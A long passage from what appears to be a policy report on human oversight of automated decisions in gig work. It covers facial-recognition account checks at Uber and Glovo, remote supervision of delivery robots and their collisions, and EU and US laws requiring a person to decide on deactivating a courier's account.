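The software also works less well on some faces than on others. Smriti Parsheera and Gaurav Jain tested four commercial tools on photographs of 32,184 Indian election candidates. Microsoft's did worst, failing to find a face in more than 1,000 of the photographs. This doesn't show how often the tool would wrongly reject a match, because matching is a separate step. Uber says it regularly tests its selfie check on people with different skin complexions.

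In the magazine's survey of 150 Uber drivers in India, almost half said that selfie problems had locked them out temporarily or permanently. Adnan Taqi, a driver in Mumbai, lost access for 48 hours after taking a selfie around dusk, and for a week after another selfie a few days later. Uber replied that it never deactivates anyone based on facial recognition alone. But a 25-second review does not explain a 48-hour lockout, so either the reviewers also rejected Taqi's photo or something kept him locked out before or after they saw it.

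### A driver who shaved off his beard

In *Ghost Work*, a book about hidden online labour, Gray and Suri (2019) imagine one of these reviews. Sam, an Uber driver in Chicago, shaves off his beard one night. His selfie the next morning doesn't match the photo on file, so Uber's software flags his account. At her kitchen table in Hyderabad, Ayesha accepts a task from CrowdFlower, a company that distributes small online jobs. She sees two thumbnail pictures, recognises the same brown eyes and dimpled cheeks in both, and clicks "okay". Sam picks up his passenger, Emily, and neither of them ever learns that Ayesha was involved.

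Gray and Suri spent time with Ayesha and workers like her but never saw her do this job. They estimated that one in 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or about 13,000 a day, depended on such a review.

In this story human review works well. Ayesha corrects the software's mistake quickly enough that Sam keeps the ride. But she is timed while she compares the photos, and she earns nothing if the time runs out or if her answer fails a later quality check. She has no real way to complain. If she had clicked the other button, Sam could not have told her about the beard, and she would never have known she cost him his income. Uber could perhaps have traced the mistake to her, but blaming her for it would have made her a moral crumple zone.

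### Pa Edrissa Manjang's suspension

In the best-known British case, a courier complained that the software that checked his selfies was racist, and Uber answered that people had made the mistake. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black man of African descent, had delivered for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019. On the evening of 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him to say it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, it wrote that he had failed a face check.

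Manjang denied sharing the account. He replied that the algorithm seemed to be racist, and that this was probably why Uber kept asking him for selfies several times a day. The next morning Uber confirmed its decision because of "continued mismatches". Manjang asked for a person to review his photos. A support agent called Ken assured him that Uber would never discriminate, but said the decision stood and he would not get a phone call. Uber also said it had reviewed his account and found repeated flags for improper use.

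Manjang brought claims of race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. In its defence, Uber gave a different explanation. It added further details after the first hearing, which appear in Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd and others* (2023). By Uber's account, this is what had happened:

1. Between September 2020 and April 2021 Manjang completed 43 checks. He chose software for 36 of them and passed them all. He chose human review for the other seven and failed one, on 1 December 2020.
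2. Uber asked him to register a substitute. He didn't, so the failure stayed on his record.
3. On 28 and 29 April 2021 someone tried to log in four times, at times and places which suggested that more than one person might be using the account.
4. Under an internal rule called McFly, four such attempts and one earlier failed check lead to deactivation.

Uber later recovered the December selfie. It was dark, but the company concluded that it "likely did match" Manjang's profile photo. If this account is right, the software accepted him every time and the human reviewers made the mistake. This one mistake is too little evidence to conclude that Uber's reviewers are generally worse than its software. If the failure was equally likely to occur in any of the 43 checks, there was about a one-in-six chance that it would occur in a check done by humans. All three reviewers also had to judge from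 the same dark photo.

Uber argued that the McFly rule was not fully automated, because people had judged the December selfie or, at least, Manjang could choose human review for every check. But those reviewers had compared two photographs five months before the deactivation, so they could not have known about the April log-ins. Uber mentioned nobody who considered both pieces of evidence before his account was closed. Under the 2018 European test, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data. The judge, who was deciding only whether the case could go to trial, described the deactivation as automated.

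### A complaint that never reached the right team

Uber had an Incident Response Team that could review deactivations. Manjang's complaint went from the first level of support to the second and stopped there, which Uber attributed to human error. Support staff had no access to the records of face checks, so Ken could hardly have found out which photo had failed. Uber later admitted that it could not establish what review, if any, Ken had carried out.

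When Uber did look into the case, the December selfie was no longer available, for privacy reasons. The company decided it could not confirm the failure and reopened the account on 16 September 2021, 139 days after closing it. It did not message Manjang to tell him. As with Foodinho's deleted shift data, a privacy measure had made evidence unavailable to a courier, but here Uber sensibly gave Manjang the benefit of the doubt. He might have been back at work in May if the complaint had reached the right team.

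Uber took much longer to explain Manjang's suspension than to correct it. It disclosed the McFly rule only after the first hearing in May 2022, and answered his questions about the April checks in a letter of May 2023, two years after the suspension.

### What the settlement left unproved

Manjang later said he could not have taken on Uber without help. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, can support people who bring discrimination claims, and it funded his case together with the drivers' union ADCU. Uber asked the tribunal to throw the case out without a full hearing. The tribunal refused in July 2022 and largely confirmed its decision after another hearing in September 2023. It had scheduled a 17-day final hearing for November 2024, but the parties settled in March 2024.

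Manjang received a payment, but the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* does not give the amount. The regulator criticised Uber for not telling him that it was deactivating his account and for giving him no effective way to challenge the technology. He was still working for Uber Eats when the case was settled.

BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* quotes Uber as saying that its check includes "robust human review" to make sure it isn't making decisions about people's livelihoods "in a vacuum, without oversight". Silicon UK's *Ex-Driver Sues Uber Eats Over ‘Racist’ Facial Recognition System* reported that Uber used the same words after the 2022 ruling. Human involvement hadn't protected Manjang, and by then Uber had already told the tribunal that its reviewers had probably misjudged the photo and that the complaint had gone to the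 wrong team.

Because the parties settled, no tribunal decided whether the software was racially biased, as the law firm BCLP points out in its *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024), although HR Magazine presented the bias as fact in its headline, *Uber Eats driver wins payout for racially biased AI checks*. Nor did the tribunal decide whether Uber's human reviewers were biased, an allegation Manjang added to his claim after learning that people had rejected his selfie. His lawyers cited research showing that people have difficulty recognising faces of another race. They asked Uber for the pass rates of the software and human checks, and for details of the reviewers' training and ethnic backgrounds. Pass rates broken down by couriers' ethnicity would have been the most useful evidence.

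The dispute over whether Uber's records were complete was not resolved. Manjang believed they left out selfies that the app had made him retake. Uber answered that the app asks for a new photo when the first is unclear, and that such a request never counts as a failed check. No one established who had tried to log in to his account in April 2021, or whether the checks were a proportionate way to prevent account sharing.

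### Glovo's face checks in Italy

Foodinho began testing face checks in November 2020. The app sometimes closed by itself during a check, and the system recorded this as a failed attempt, which could block a courier without cause. No reviewer could have corrected this fault by comparing photos. Foodinho stopped the checks in July 2022.

The selfie checks returned in early February 2023 as a test on 3.28% of active couriers. The app asked these couriers for a selfie once a day while Foodinho looked for errors. The company raised the share to 18.33% on 20 February, lowered it to 15.55% a week later and raised it to 32.61% on 13 March. By September it was using the checks throughout Italy. Starting with a small group was sensible, because a remaining bug would have affected far fewer people.

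Couriers who failed or skipped a check could still work the slots they had already booked but could not book new ones until they passed. This was milder than immediate deactivation, but new slots opened only twice a week, so a courier who failed shortly before one of those times could lose several days' work. When Foodinho described the procedure to the inspectors, it did not mention anyone who would look at a rejected selfie.

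In November 2024, the regulator prohibited any further use of facial recognition on couriers, mainly because it lacked a specific legal basis, QuotidianoPiù (2024) reported. European law generally forbids using biometric data to identify people, so employers need such a basis, with safeguards for workers. Foodinho relied partly on a collective agreement and on a protocol against labour exploitation signed with the local prefecture, but Garante Privacy found that neither mentioned biometric data. Adding human reviewers would therefore not have made the checks lawful.

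The regulator also doubted that Foodinho needed the checks, because it had delivered food for more than seven months without them. The regulator has since acted against face recognition outside the delivery business too, suspending a boarding system at Milan's Linate airport that kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive without giving them adequate control over it (Garante Privacy, 2026).

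Even a perfect face check would not stop account renting, because the account holder can take the selfie and then hand over the phone. Foodinho admitted that the checks were not enough on their own but considered them an effective deterrent. That is plausible, since daily checks require the account holder to be available every day. But when a check does catch someone, the courier renting the account, whom the checks are supposed to protect, is the first to lose their income.

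## Dispatchers and remote robot operators who correct deliveries as they happen

Dispatchers and remote robot operators step in during a delivery, so they can sometimes fix a mistake before anyone loses money or gets hurt. The people who check couriers' selfies, by contrast, see a case only after the software has flagged someone.

### A small delivery service in Colorado

Nosh is a food delivery service in northern Colorado, funded partly by local restaurants that get a vote on how it operates. *Understanding Human Intervention in the Platform Economy* (Dalal, Chiem and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who used Nosh or worked for it: ten customers, seven restaurateurs, six couriers and five administrators, two of them dispatchers. The interviews took place between August and December 2021 and lasted about an hour each. Three of the researchers analysed the same batch of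 transcripts separately, compared their results and then sorted all the interviews by theme.

Software assigns Nosh's orders and plans the routes, while dispatchers watch for problems. In one case, a courier had picked up one meal and was waiting for a second at a restaurant that had forgotten to start its order timer. The first meal was getting cold. The courier told a dispatcher, who changed the route by hand so the courier could deliver the first meal immediately, without a penalty for leaving the second. Couriers also described getting an order from a distant restaurant just before the end of a shift. They could ask a dispatcher in the chat to reassign it.

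In both situations the courier had information that the software had not used, and the dispatcher could act on it at once. This comes closer to the 2018 test for meaningful review than anything Uber offered the drivers in Amsterdam.

This work takes time, money and local knowledge. Administrators used an average of four programs at once for tasks such as managing couriers' shifts, answering customers and arranging refunds, while also answering calls from restaurants. One administrator wanted better software that combined these tasks, but Nosh could not afford it. The administrators also had to calm couriers angry about long waits at restaurants, and wrote message templates to help them do so.

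Couriers did some of the repairs themselves. One phoned every restaurant to ask when the order would be ready and tripled the answer.

Nosh caused some of these problems itself. Restaurants needed a separate tablet for its orders, whereas the large platforms connect to the systems restaurants already use. Couriers thought the awkward tablet was one reason restaurants forgot the timers, so a service with better software might need fewer dispatchers. The study also covers only one company, and the people who volunteered for it probably had strong opinions. Many had chosen Nosh because they disliked its larger competitors. The interviews are good evidence of what a dispatcher can do, but they do not measure how often the software failed or how many failures the dispatchers caught.

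### Why large platforms find this harder

One courier recalled that DoorDash, a large American delivery platform, tracked whether couriers were heading towards the restaurant. If they weren't, it threatened to give the order to someone else, even when the food would not be ready for a long time. At Nosh, the same courier could wait elsewhere.

Dalal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to size and money. Nosh hires its dispatchers locally, so they are likely to know which roads close in heavy snow. The large platforms operate nationally and have no local support staff of this kind. Nosh also interviews its couriers and manages dozens of them, not thousands, which makes it easier to believe a courier who says a restaurant is running late. A large platform has to expect that some couriers will invent excuses to drop badly paid orders.

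Nosh has a stronger reason than the large platforms do to keep restaurants happy, because it depends on their investment and commissions, while the large platforms can also raise money from outside investors. The large platforms could still set up regional teams of dispatchers, but they would have to pay for the teams and give the dispatchers the power to change orders.

Nosh's staff doubted that they could keep working the same way if the company grew. Its data analyst thought the existing systems would break down in a big city.

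### When a robot needs a person

Delivery robots carry meals or groceries along the pavement in a locked compartment. No courier is with them to call a restaurant or notice a closed road, so when the software cannot handle a situation, someone has to help remotely.

The American company Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 robots at the end of 2025. By the end of March 2026 it was operating in 44 cities, according to Kataria (2026), in *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*. Its annual report, Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, describes how people and software share the work:

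1. The software uses cameras, lasers and ultrasonic sensors to recognise pavements, crossings, traffic lights and obstacles, and predicts where people and vehicles will move.
2. Remote supervisors monitor the fleet by video. They can help a robot at a crossing or when it cannot get past something.
3. If a robot has broken down or its battery is too low to get home, a member of staff goes out to fetch or repair it.

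The robot's emergency brake is supposed to override any supervisor's command that would cause a collision. Serve Robotics argues that robots that depend mainly on human oversight cannot reach the highest level of safety, because people make mistakes. It also lists human supervision among the possible causes of accidents that could harm its business. European data protection law treats a person as a safeguard against software, but here software also checks the supervisor, which makes sense because the supervisor sees the street only through a camera and a mobile connection.

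Starship Technologies, an Estonian company with several thousand robots, relies on people less. Its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* that the robots generally drive themselves and that an office team takes over when necessary. Nobody watches them constantly, and he said that doing so would be neither physically possible nor economically sustainable.

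It is less clear how Coco Robotics, a Californian company, divides the work between pilots and software. IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions* describes its robots as remotely piloted, but Coco has blamed one incident on several robots rerouting at the same time, which sounds more like software than several pilots making the same choice. Kiwibot, another delivery robot company, used operators in Colombia in its early years, so a robot's operator need not be in the same country as the robot.

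A delivery company can need more human help in total even as each of its robots needs less. Starship had 127 robots in 2018, which drove 116,000 kilometres that year, and 2,414 robots in 2025, which drove 5.2 million. Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza* reports the company's statement that it has cut human interventions per kilometre by seven eighths. If that reduction covers the same years, annual interventions fell by about 70% per robot but still grew between five- and sixfold in total, because the distance driven grew about 45-fold. Starship's figure is relative, so readers can't tell from it whether a robot now needs help every kilometre or every hundred.

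### How many robots one person can help

Serve's annual report says a single supervisor can oversee "multiple deliveries simultaneously", a phrase that doesn't specify how many. The trade publication BTW Media found no public figure for how often Serve's robots need remote help. Its article *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* points out that this frequency largely determines whether the robots save money, because each intervention takes staff time.

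The size of Serve's workforce gives only a rough idea of how many robots each person supervises. About 49% of its 380 employees worked in operations at the end of 2025, or one operations employee for every 11 robots. But some of them repair robots instead of supervising them, contractors may do part of the work, and not every robot is on the street at once.

An invented example shows why the ratio matters. Suppose each robot needs help every 30 minutes on average, and each request takes the operator 1.5 minutes. Ten robots send 20 requests an hour, which take 30 minutes to handle, so the operator is busy half the time. In a simple queueing model, the average wait is:

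average wait = time per request × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

For ten robots, the wait is 1.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5 minutes. For 15 robots, the operator is busy 75% of the time, and the wait is 1.5 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 4.5 minutes.

| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait more than five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.5 minutes | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 9% |
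| 15 | 75% | 4.5 minutes | 33% |
| 18 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 64% |

Moving from ten robots to 15 saves the company a third of the operator's time per robot but triples the average wait. With 20 robots, the operator would have no spare time, and the queue would keep growing. An operator who seems idle for half the shift is therefore worth paying for, because the free time allows a quick response when two requests arrive together.

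The model assumes that one operator handles requests in the order they arrive, that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that most take less than 1.5 minutes while a few take much longer. It also assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many robots are already waiting, which is unrealistic because a waiting robot cannot get stuck again. If each robot instead drives for an average of 30 minutes after every intervention, the waits fall to about 1 minute for 10 robots and 2.1 minutes for 15.

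In other respects the model is too optimistic. Snow, a street festival or a fault in the mobile network can stop many robots at once. If ten of them need help from one operator at the same moment and each takes 1.5 minutes, the last one waits 13.5 minutes. A company could keep extra operators on call for such days, or let the operator deal with the most dangerous situation first. A robot that stops in the middle of a road needs help within seconds, while a delay beside a wall may only mean that the food arrives cold. Starship has given its robots a simple back-up computer, used only to get them across the road if the main system fails during a crossing.

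In January 2026 a train in Miami hit a Coco robot that had stopped on the tracks, according to ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란*. Even a one- or two-minute wait could be too long on train tracks.

### A red light in Tallinn

A remote operator who waits for requests can help only if the software recognises that something is wrong. On 26 October 2026, a Starship robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and several standing passengers fell, but the bus still hit the robot. Up to nine people were injured, according to the city's transport company, TLT (Rhein-Zeitung, *Mehrere Verletzte*, 2026).

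Starship said the robot had misread the signals. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* lists several possible causes that Aaviksoo gave. It was dark, a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, and the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. The robot's light sensor had also malfunctioned. He added that the lack of oncoming vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision to cross.

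Starship has not said outright whether anyone was watching, but Aaviksoo's account suggests nobody was, since he said the robot contacted the office team after the collision. If the software mistook the red light for green, nothing would have prompted it to request help before crossing. Fewer robots per operator would not have prevented the accident unless someone had to approve every crossing. Starship could require approval only at junctions where its software has trouble reading the lights, which would cost much less than watching every robot.

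The two companies disagree about what happened next. TLT's board member Andrei Novikov said the robot had fled. According to Aaviksoo, the office team moved it to the kerb, where it stayed for about ten minutes. He said the bus had left and the company had seen no police or rescue vehicles. The bus driver had asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, and nobody did. The driver and TLT's control centre then decided to continue the route, but TLT later reported the accident to the police and received a health complaint from a passenger.

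Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction during an internal investigation, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Much of the public evidence comes from the camera on the bus, as it did for an earlier collision in Tallinn in April 2020, when a delivery robot drove into the wheel of a turning bus. The driver told Rus.Postimees (*Невозможное возможно?*) that a representative of the robot company first called this impossible, and accepted that the robot had caused the collision only after watching the recording.

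### Broken glass and a blocked pavement in Chicago

Two delivery robots broke bus shelter panels in Chicago within three days in late March 2026. A Serve robot drove straight into a glass side panel in the West Town neighbourhood on the Sunday, and a Coco robot broke a panel in Old Town on the Tuesday. Nobody was hurt. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, Serve promised to review its crash, while Coco called its own "rare" and "isolated" and said its robots had never hit such a structure before in more than a million miles of deliveries.

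Coco also said it was taking full responsibility for the repair cost, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. IBTimes Singapore reported that both companies paid. The companies were accountable for the damage fairly quickly, but in their reported statements neither explained the cause or mentioned whether an operator had been watching or steering. A safety system on Serve's robot must have failed too, because the robot should have detected the obstacle and stopped even if a supervisor had told it to drive on.

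On 31 August 2026 a woman out for a run filmed a group of Coco robots blocking a pavement in Chicago. Coco apologised and said that a "deployment error" had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station in the morning, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The queueing model leaves out this kind of bunching. An operator could have moved the robots one at a time, but it would have been better to stop the whole group from setting off.

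The city's pilot programme for the robots ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it. The mayor, Brandon Johnson, said the programme is meant to test how well the robots perform. To judge that, the city would need to know how often people have to intervene, as well as how many shelters the robots break.

### Who answers for the robot

Estonia added delivery robots to its Traffic Act in 2017. A car driver turning into a road has to give way to a robot crossing it, as Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus* explained after an early collision. Maria Pashkevich of the Estonian Transport Administration told ERR News that a robot must also make sure it is safe to cross, give way where required and not endanger other people. After an accident, its operator or user must ensure that it stops and poses no further danger. Starship's office team arguably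 met this requirement by moving the robot to the kerb.

The operator must also notify the emergency services if someone has been injured or killed, but only if the operator can recognise this, for instance through a camera. In Tallinn the injured people were inside the bus, where a robot's camera could hardly have shown them. The condition is fair to individual operators, who should not be blamed for what they could not see. But it means that a company with poor cameras or few operators may have less to report. A duty to report every collision with a vehicle would not have this weakness.

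The injured passengers do not have to prove what went wrong with the robot. Lauri Potsepp of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau explained that they can claim from the bus's insurer regardless of who caused the accident. If the robot or its operator was at fault, the insurer can then recover the money from the robot's owner. This protects passengers well, because an insurer is much better placed than they are to argue with a technology company about sensor data. Press reports do not make entirely clear who owns the robot. ERR News calls it one of Starship's machines, while El Cronista writes that it belongs to Bolt, the Estonian company whose name it carried.

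bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that under Estonian law, the remote operator of a taxi counts as its driver and bears full responsibility for the vehicle. Police said the operator in the crash had stopped at a red light and then driven on through the junction. The taxi company, Bliq, attributed the crash to human error and said its systems had worked normally.

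This rule suits someone who steers a single taxi with a clear view of the road. It would be unfair to an employee who looks after 15 robots and learns of a crossing only after a robot has been hit. That person had no control over the decision to cross, and holding them responsible as the driver would make them a moral crumple zone.

### What a completed delivery leaves out

When an operator rescues a robot, the customer gets the food and may never find out that anything went wrong. *Robotics and Edge AI*, published by NVIDIA, a chip company that supplies and has backed Serve, reports that Serve's robots have made more than 100,000 "autonomous deliveries" with a 99.8% completion rate. The figure shows that very few deliveries fail altogether, but not how many succeeded because an operator helped.

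In the queueing example, a robot on a half-hour trip needs help once on average. If requests come at random times, about 63% of these trips would involve an operator at least once, and the company could still complete 99.8% of all its half-hour trips. Another company's robots might need help on one trip in a hundred and have the same completion rate. Customers would see no difference, but if operators lost their connection, far more of the first company's trips would be disrupted.

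At Nosh, too, when a dispatcher reroutes a courier around a late order, the meal arrives warm, but the restaurant may forget the timer again the next day. Unless someone records the reason for each change, the company cannot tell whether it needs to improve its software, simplify the tablet or talk to a particular restaurant.

Accident statistics also miss failures. Before the October collision, Estonia's official register listed no accidents in which a delivery robot had injured anyone. Pashkevich warned that there may have been some that people did not report to the police. Near misses are even less likely to appear in the register.

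Regulators could ask robot companies to publish, for each city:

- the number of interventions per 1,000 kilometres, divided into those the robot requested and those a person or the emergency brake started
- how long robots waited for help, including the longest waits
- how many robots each operator supervised at the busiest times
- collisions and near misses, whether or not an operator was involved

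Like a low override rate, a low intervention rate is hard to interpret, because the software may cope well or may fail to detect when it needs help. Companies that must publish only this number might also set their robots to request help less often. The robot in Tallinn probably counted as needing no intervention until the bus hit it. Aaviksoo told reporters that Starship's robots had successfully passed that junction more than 4,000 times. He did not say how often an operator had helped, or whether any of the robots had crossed on red when no bus was coming.

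## Laws that require a person to decide on a courier's account

When software blocks a courier's account, the courier may wait days before anyone looks at the case. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate these blocks. Some of their rules require a person to decide before the account is blocked, others require a person to decide only afterwards, and the weakest require only that a person be available.

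A hypothetical case shows how much the differences matter. Software flags a courier for fraud at 9 p.m. on Friday 4 December 2026 because three customers have reported missing meals that week. All three live in a building where somebody steals deliveries from the lobby. The courier earns most of her money at weekends, and the company's support office reopens on Monday.

### What the EU directive requires

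The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It is best known for presuming that people are employees if the platform directs and controls their work. Most of its rules on software also protect the self-employed:

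| Article | What the platform must do | Wording or time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10(1) | Evaluate, with workers' representatives, how the systems' decisions affect people | At least "every two years" |
| 10(2) | Employ enough staff to oversee the systems and overrule them | Staff need "competence, training and authority" |
| 10(2) | Protect these staff from punishment for doing so | No "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" |
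| 10(5) | Have a person decide on any restriction, suspension or closure of an account | The decision "shall be taken by a human being" |
| 11(1) | Give written reasons and name a contact person who can discuss them | Reasons at the latest on the day the decision takes effect |
| 11(2) | Review the decision if the worker asks | A substantiated written reply within two weeks of the request |
| 11(3) | Correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if that is impossible | Within two weeks of the decision |

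Article 10(5) goes further than the GDPR, which lets software close an account in some circumstances if the courier can then ask for a person to intervene. The European Union explained in the directive's recitals, its introductory notes, that a person should always take these decisions because they affect workers so seriously. The recitals define restricting an account as any limit on someone's ability to work through it. On that definition, the rule would cover Foodinho's automatic blocks as well as its deactivations, including a block after a failed selfie check. The directive still allows platforms to compare a courier with her own earlier photo where other laws permit it.

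The protection from punishment addresses the fear that kept staff at Poland's employment services from overruling the algorithm. The directive also requires platforms to prevent a wrongful decision from happening again, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system. Besides reopening the courier's account, the company would have to stop its software from attributing thefts in that lobby to whoever delivers there.

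### Gaps in the wording

The directive does not define what counts as a decision taken by a human being. It requires the contact person and the staff who oversee the systems to have competence, training and authority, but Article 10(5) does not set this requirement for the person who decides whether to block an account. A company could therefore have a night-shift employee confirm every alert with a click. A court might rule that confirming an alert is not taking a decision, much as the Amsterdam appeal court dismissed Uber's reviews as symbolic.

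Read literally, the two-week limits can also require the company to correct a wrongful decision before it has to answer the courier's request for a review. If she asks for a review on Wednesday 9 December, the company has until 23 December to reply. But it must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it, which in her case means by 18 December, five days earlier.

Some couriers may have no right to the explanation or the review. Article 11 excludes "business users", a term from a 2019 EU regulation for people who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform as a business. A company could argue that self-employed couriers are business users. Article 10(5) has no such exclusion, so a person would still have to decide whether to block the account.

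The regular evaluation depends on workers' representatives, and many couriers have none. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell cite a January 2026 ruling by Germany's Federal Labour Court that a delivery area run purely through an app cannot have its own works council. In Ireland, many companies do not recognise unions.

If nobody looks at the courier's case, the data protection authority can fine the company up to the maximum that applied to Uber in 2026. She can claim compensation, and a court can order the company to hand over its evidence, even if confidential. But the directive does not make a block invalid just because software imposed it, so her account would not automatically reopen.

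### Four countries on time

The directive binds governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), published by the news site EUobserver, reports that all the others missed it. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive.

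Estonian law requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers* reports that platforms have 14 days to answer a request for review, and must reverse a mistake or pay compensation. Parliament passed the law by 51 votes to 22. After lobbying by Bolt and Wolt, Estonia adopted only the minimum required by the EU directive.

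Lithuania's parliament approved its changes by 93 votes to three, and they apply from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*. Fines for violations will start in 2028, according to tv3.lt's *Pavežėjams ir kurjeriams*, so a platform that ignores the new rules in the first year faces no fine under them.

In late November eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had admitted that France would be late (Human Rights Watch, *EU*, 2026). Denmark was also among the eight (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Czechia has published a draft whose main provisions should apply from 1 January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that Czechia will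 use the directive as a pretext to weaken labour law in other sectors (Europinione, *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma*, 2026, a summary of the EUobserver article).

The Commission can take governments that miss a directive's deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for putting a directive on whistle-blowers into law late. But employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the platform directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting to see whether the EU weakens it.

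### What a courier in Berlin can use meanwhile

If the courier works in Berlin, she cannot enforce Article 10(5) against the company, because the Court of Justice has held since 1986 that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties. German courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. She could also try to sue Germany for losses its delay caused, but hardly anyone would sue over one weekend's pay.

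If software alone blocked the courier, she can still ask for human intervention under the GDPR. The company normally has a month to tell her what it has done about her request, twice as long as under the directive, and can extend the deadline by two months in complex cases.

### Seattle's signed statement

Seattle's ordinance on deactivating app-based workers, which took effect on 1 January 2025, covers delivery and other services but not ride-hailing. When the ordinance passed, the Seattle City Council (2023) promised "human review of all deactivations". The deactivation rules in *Ordinance 126878* (Seattle City Council, 2023) instead require "a fair and objective investigation" before a deactivation. The company must show that a violation more likely than not occurred and that deactivation is a proportionate penalty. It may not deactivate anyone solely because of their average customer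 rating.

Under the ordinance, someone with the authority to reinstate the worker must certify that the records behind the deactivation are accurate. That person must also certify the company's answer if the worker challenges the deactivation. The support agent who told Pa Edrissa Manjang that Uber's decision stood could not have signed such a certification without the authority to reopen his account. But certifying that the records are accurate does not prove that the signer considered whether the decision was fair.

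The company must give the worker a copy of the evidence, with the date, time and place of every incident, and keep these records for three years. Under this rule, Uber would have had to keep the dark selfie that counted against Manjang.

Normally the company must also give 14 days' notice, which would let the courier work through the weekend. But the ordinance classes fraud as "egregious misconduct", so the company may block the account first and then take up to 14 days to investigate. It must still send the notice and the certified records by the time the block takes effect. Someone who can reopen the account would therefore have to sign on Friday evening, even if the investigation had barely begun.

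A suspension of less than 48 hours does not count as a deactivation if the cause is unrelated to the worker's behaviour, such as a problem with account security. If the company suspected that someone had stolen the courier's password, it could lock her out for almost two days without investigating or certifying anything.

According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' guidance, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, until 31 May 2027 officials may investigate only whether a company followed the procedure, not whether its reason for a deactivation was permissible. They can ask for the certified records, and companies must also send the city aggregated data every quarter.

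A worker can dispute the reason for her deactivation without waiting for the city. She has 90 days to challenge it internally, and can sue once the company has replied or 14 days have passed. In June 2026, a former DoorDash driver filed a proposed class action claiming that the company had cut him off without proper notice or justification (Adlin, 2026, *DoorDash Sued For Kicking Off Seattle Drivers Without Notice*).

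### The companies' lawsuits

Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart asked a federal court to block Seattle's ordinance, arguing that it violated free speech. The court refused, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in March 2026 (*Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle*, 2026). The majority found that the ordinance regulates conduct, not speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Lose Appeal to Block Seattle Gig Worker Law* (2026).

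In October the appeal court withdrew that finding. Morse (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Drops Speech Holding In Seattle Gig Worker Ruling* that the court now assumes the law involves speech but holds that it passes the constitutional test anyway. The ordinance stays in force. Both rulings concerned a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while a case continues, so they did not finally decide the companies' claims.

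New York City's law on deactivating ride-hailing drivers has had less success. A federal judge blocked it in July 2026, a week before it was due to take effect. CNA's *Uber, Lyft win court block on NYC law requiring notice* reports that he thought the law would severely impair the companies' contracts while protecting only a narrow class of drivers. The law could have required companies to take back drivers they had deactivated since 2019 solely because those drivers had not received notice. Smith's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* (2026) reports that unions have asked an appeal court to lift the block.

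The city has a separate law for couriers, which requires formal notice and an investigation. Uber, Amazon and Instacart sued over it in October, also arguing that it interferes with their contracts (Chiem, 2026, *Uber, Amazon, Instacart Fight NYC Courier Deactivation Law*). In late November the city asked the court to uphold the law.

### From a "final" decision-maker to someone on request

Other American rules on human review mostly concern health care, schools, government and the courts. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, shows how widely their wording varies. Applied to the blocked courier, the different versions would lead to very different reviews:

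| Wording | Where it appears | What it would mean for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer must compile independent evidence | A 2026 California bill on employment decisions, SB 947 | Someone has to look beyond the fraud score, for instance by asking her about the building |
| A person must be the "final" decision-maker | Several bills | Someone approves the block, perhaps with a click |
| "Human involvement" | A 2025 Virginia law on criminal justice | Someone takes part, but it is unclear how |
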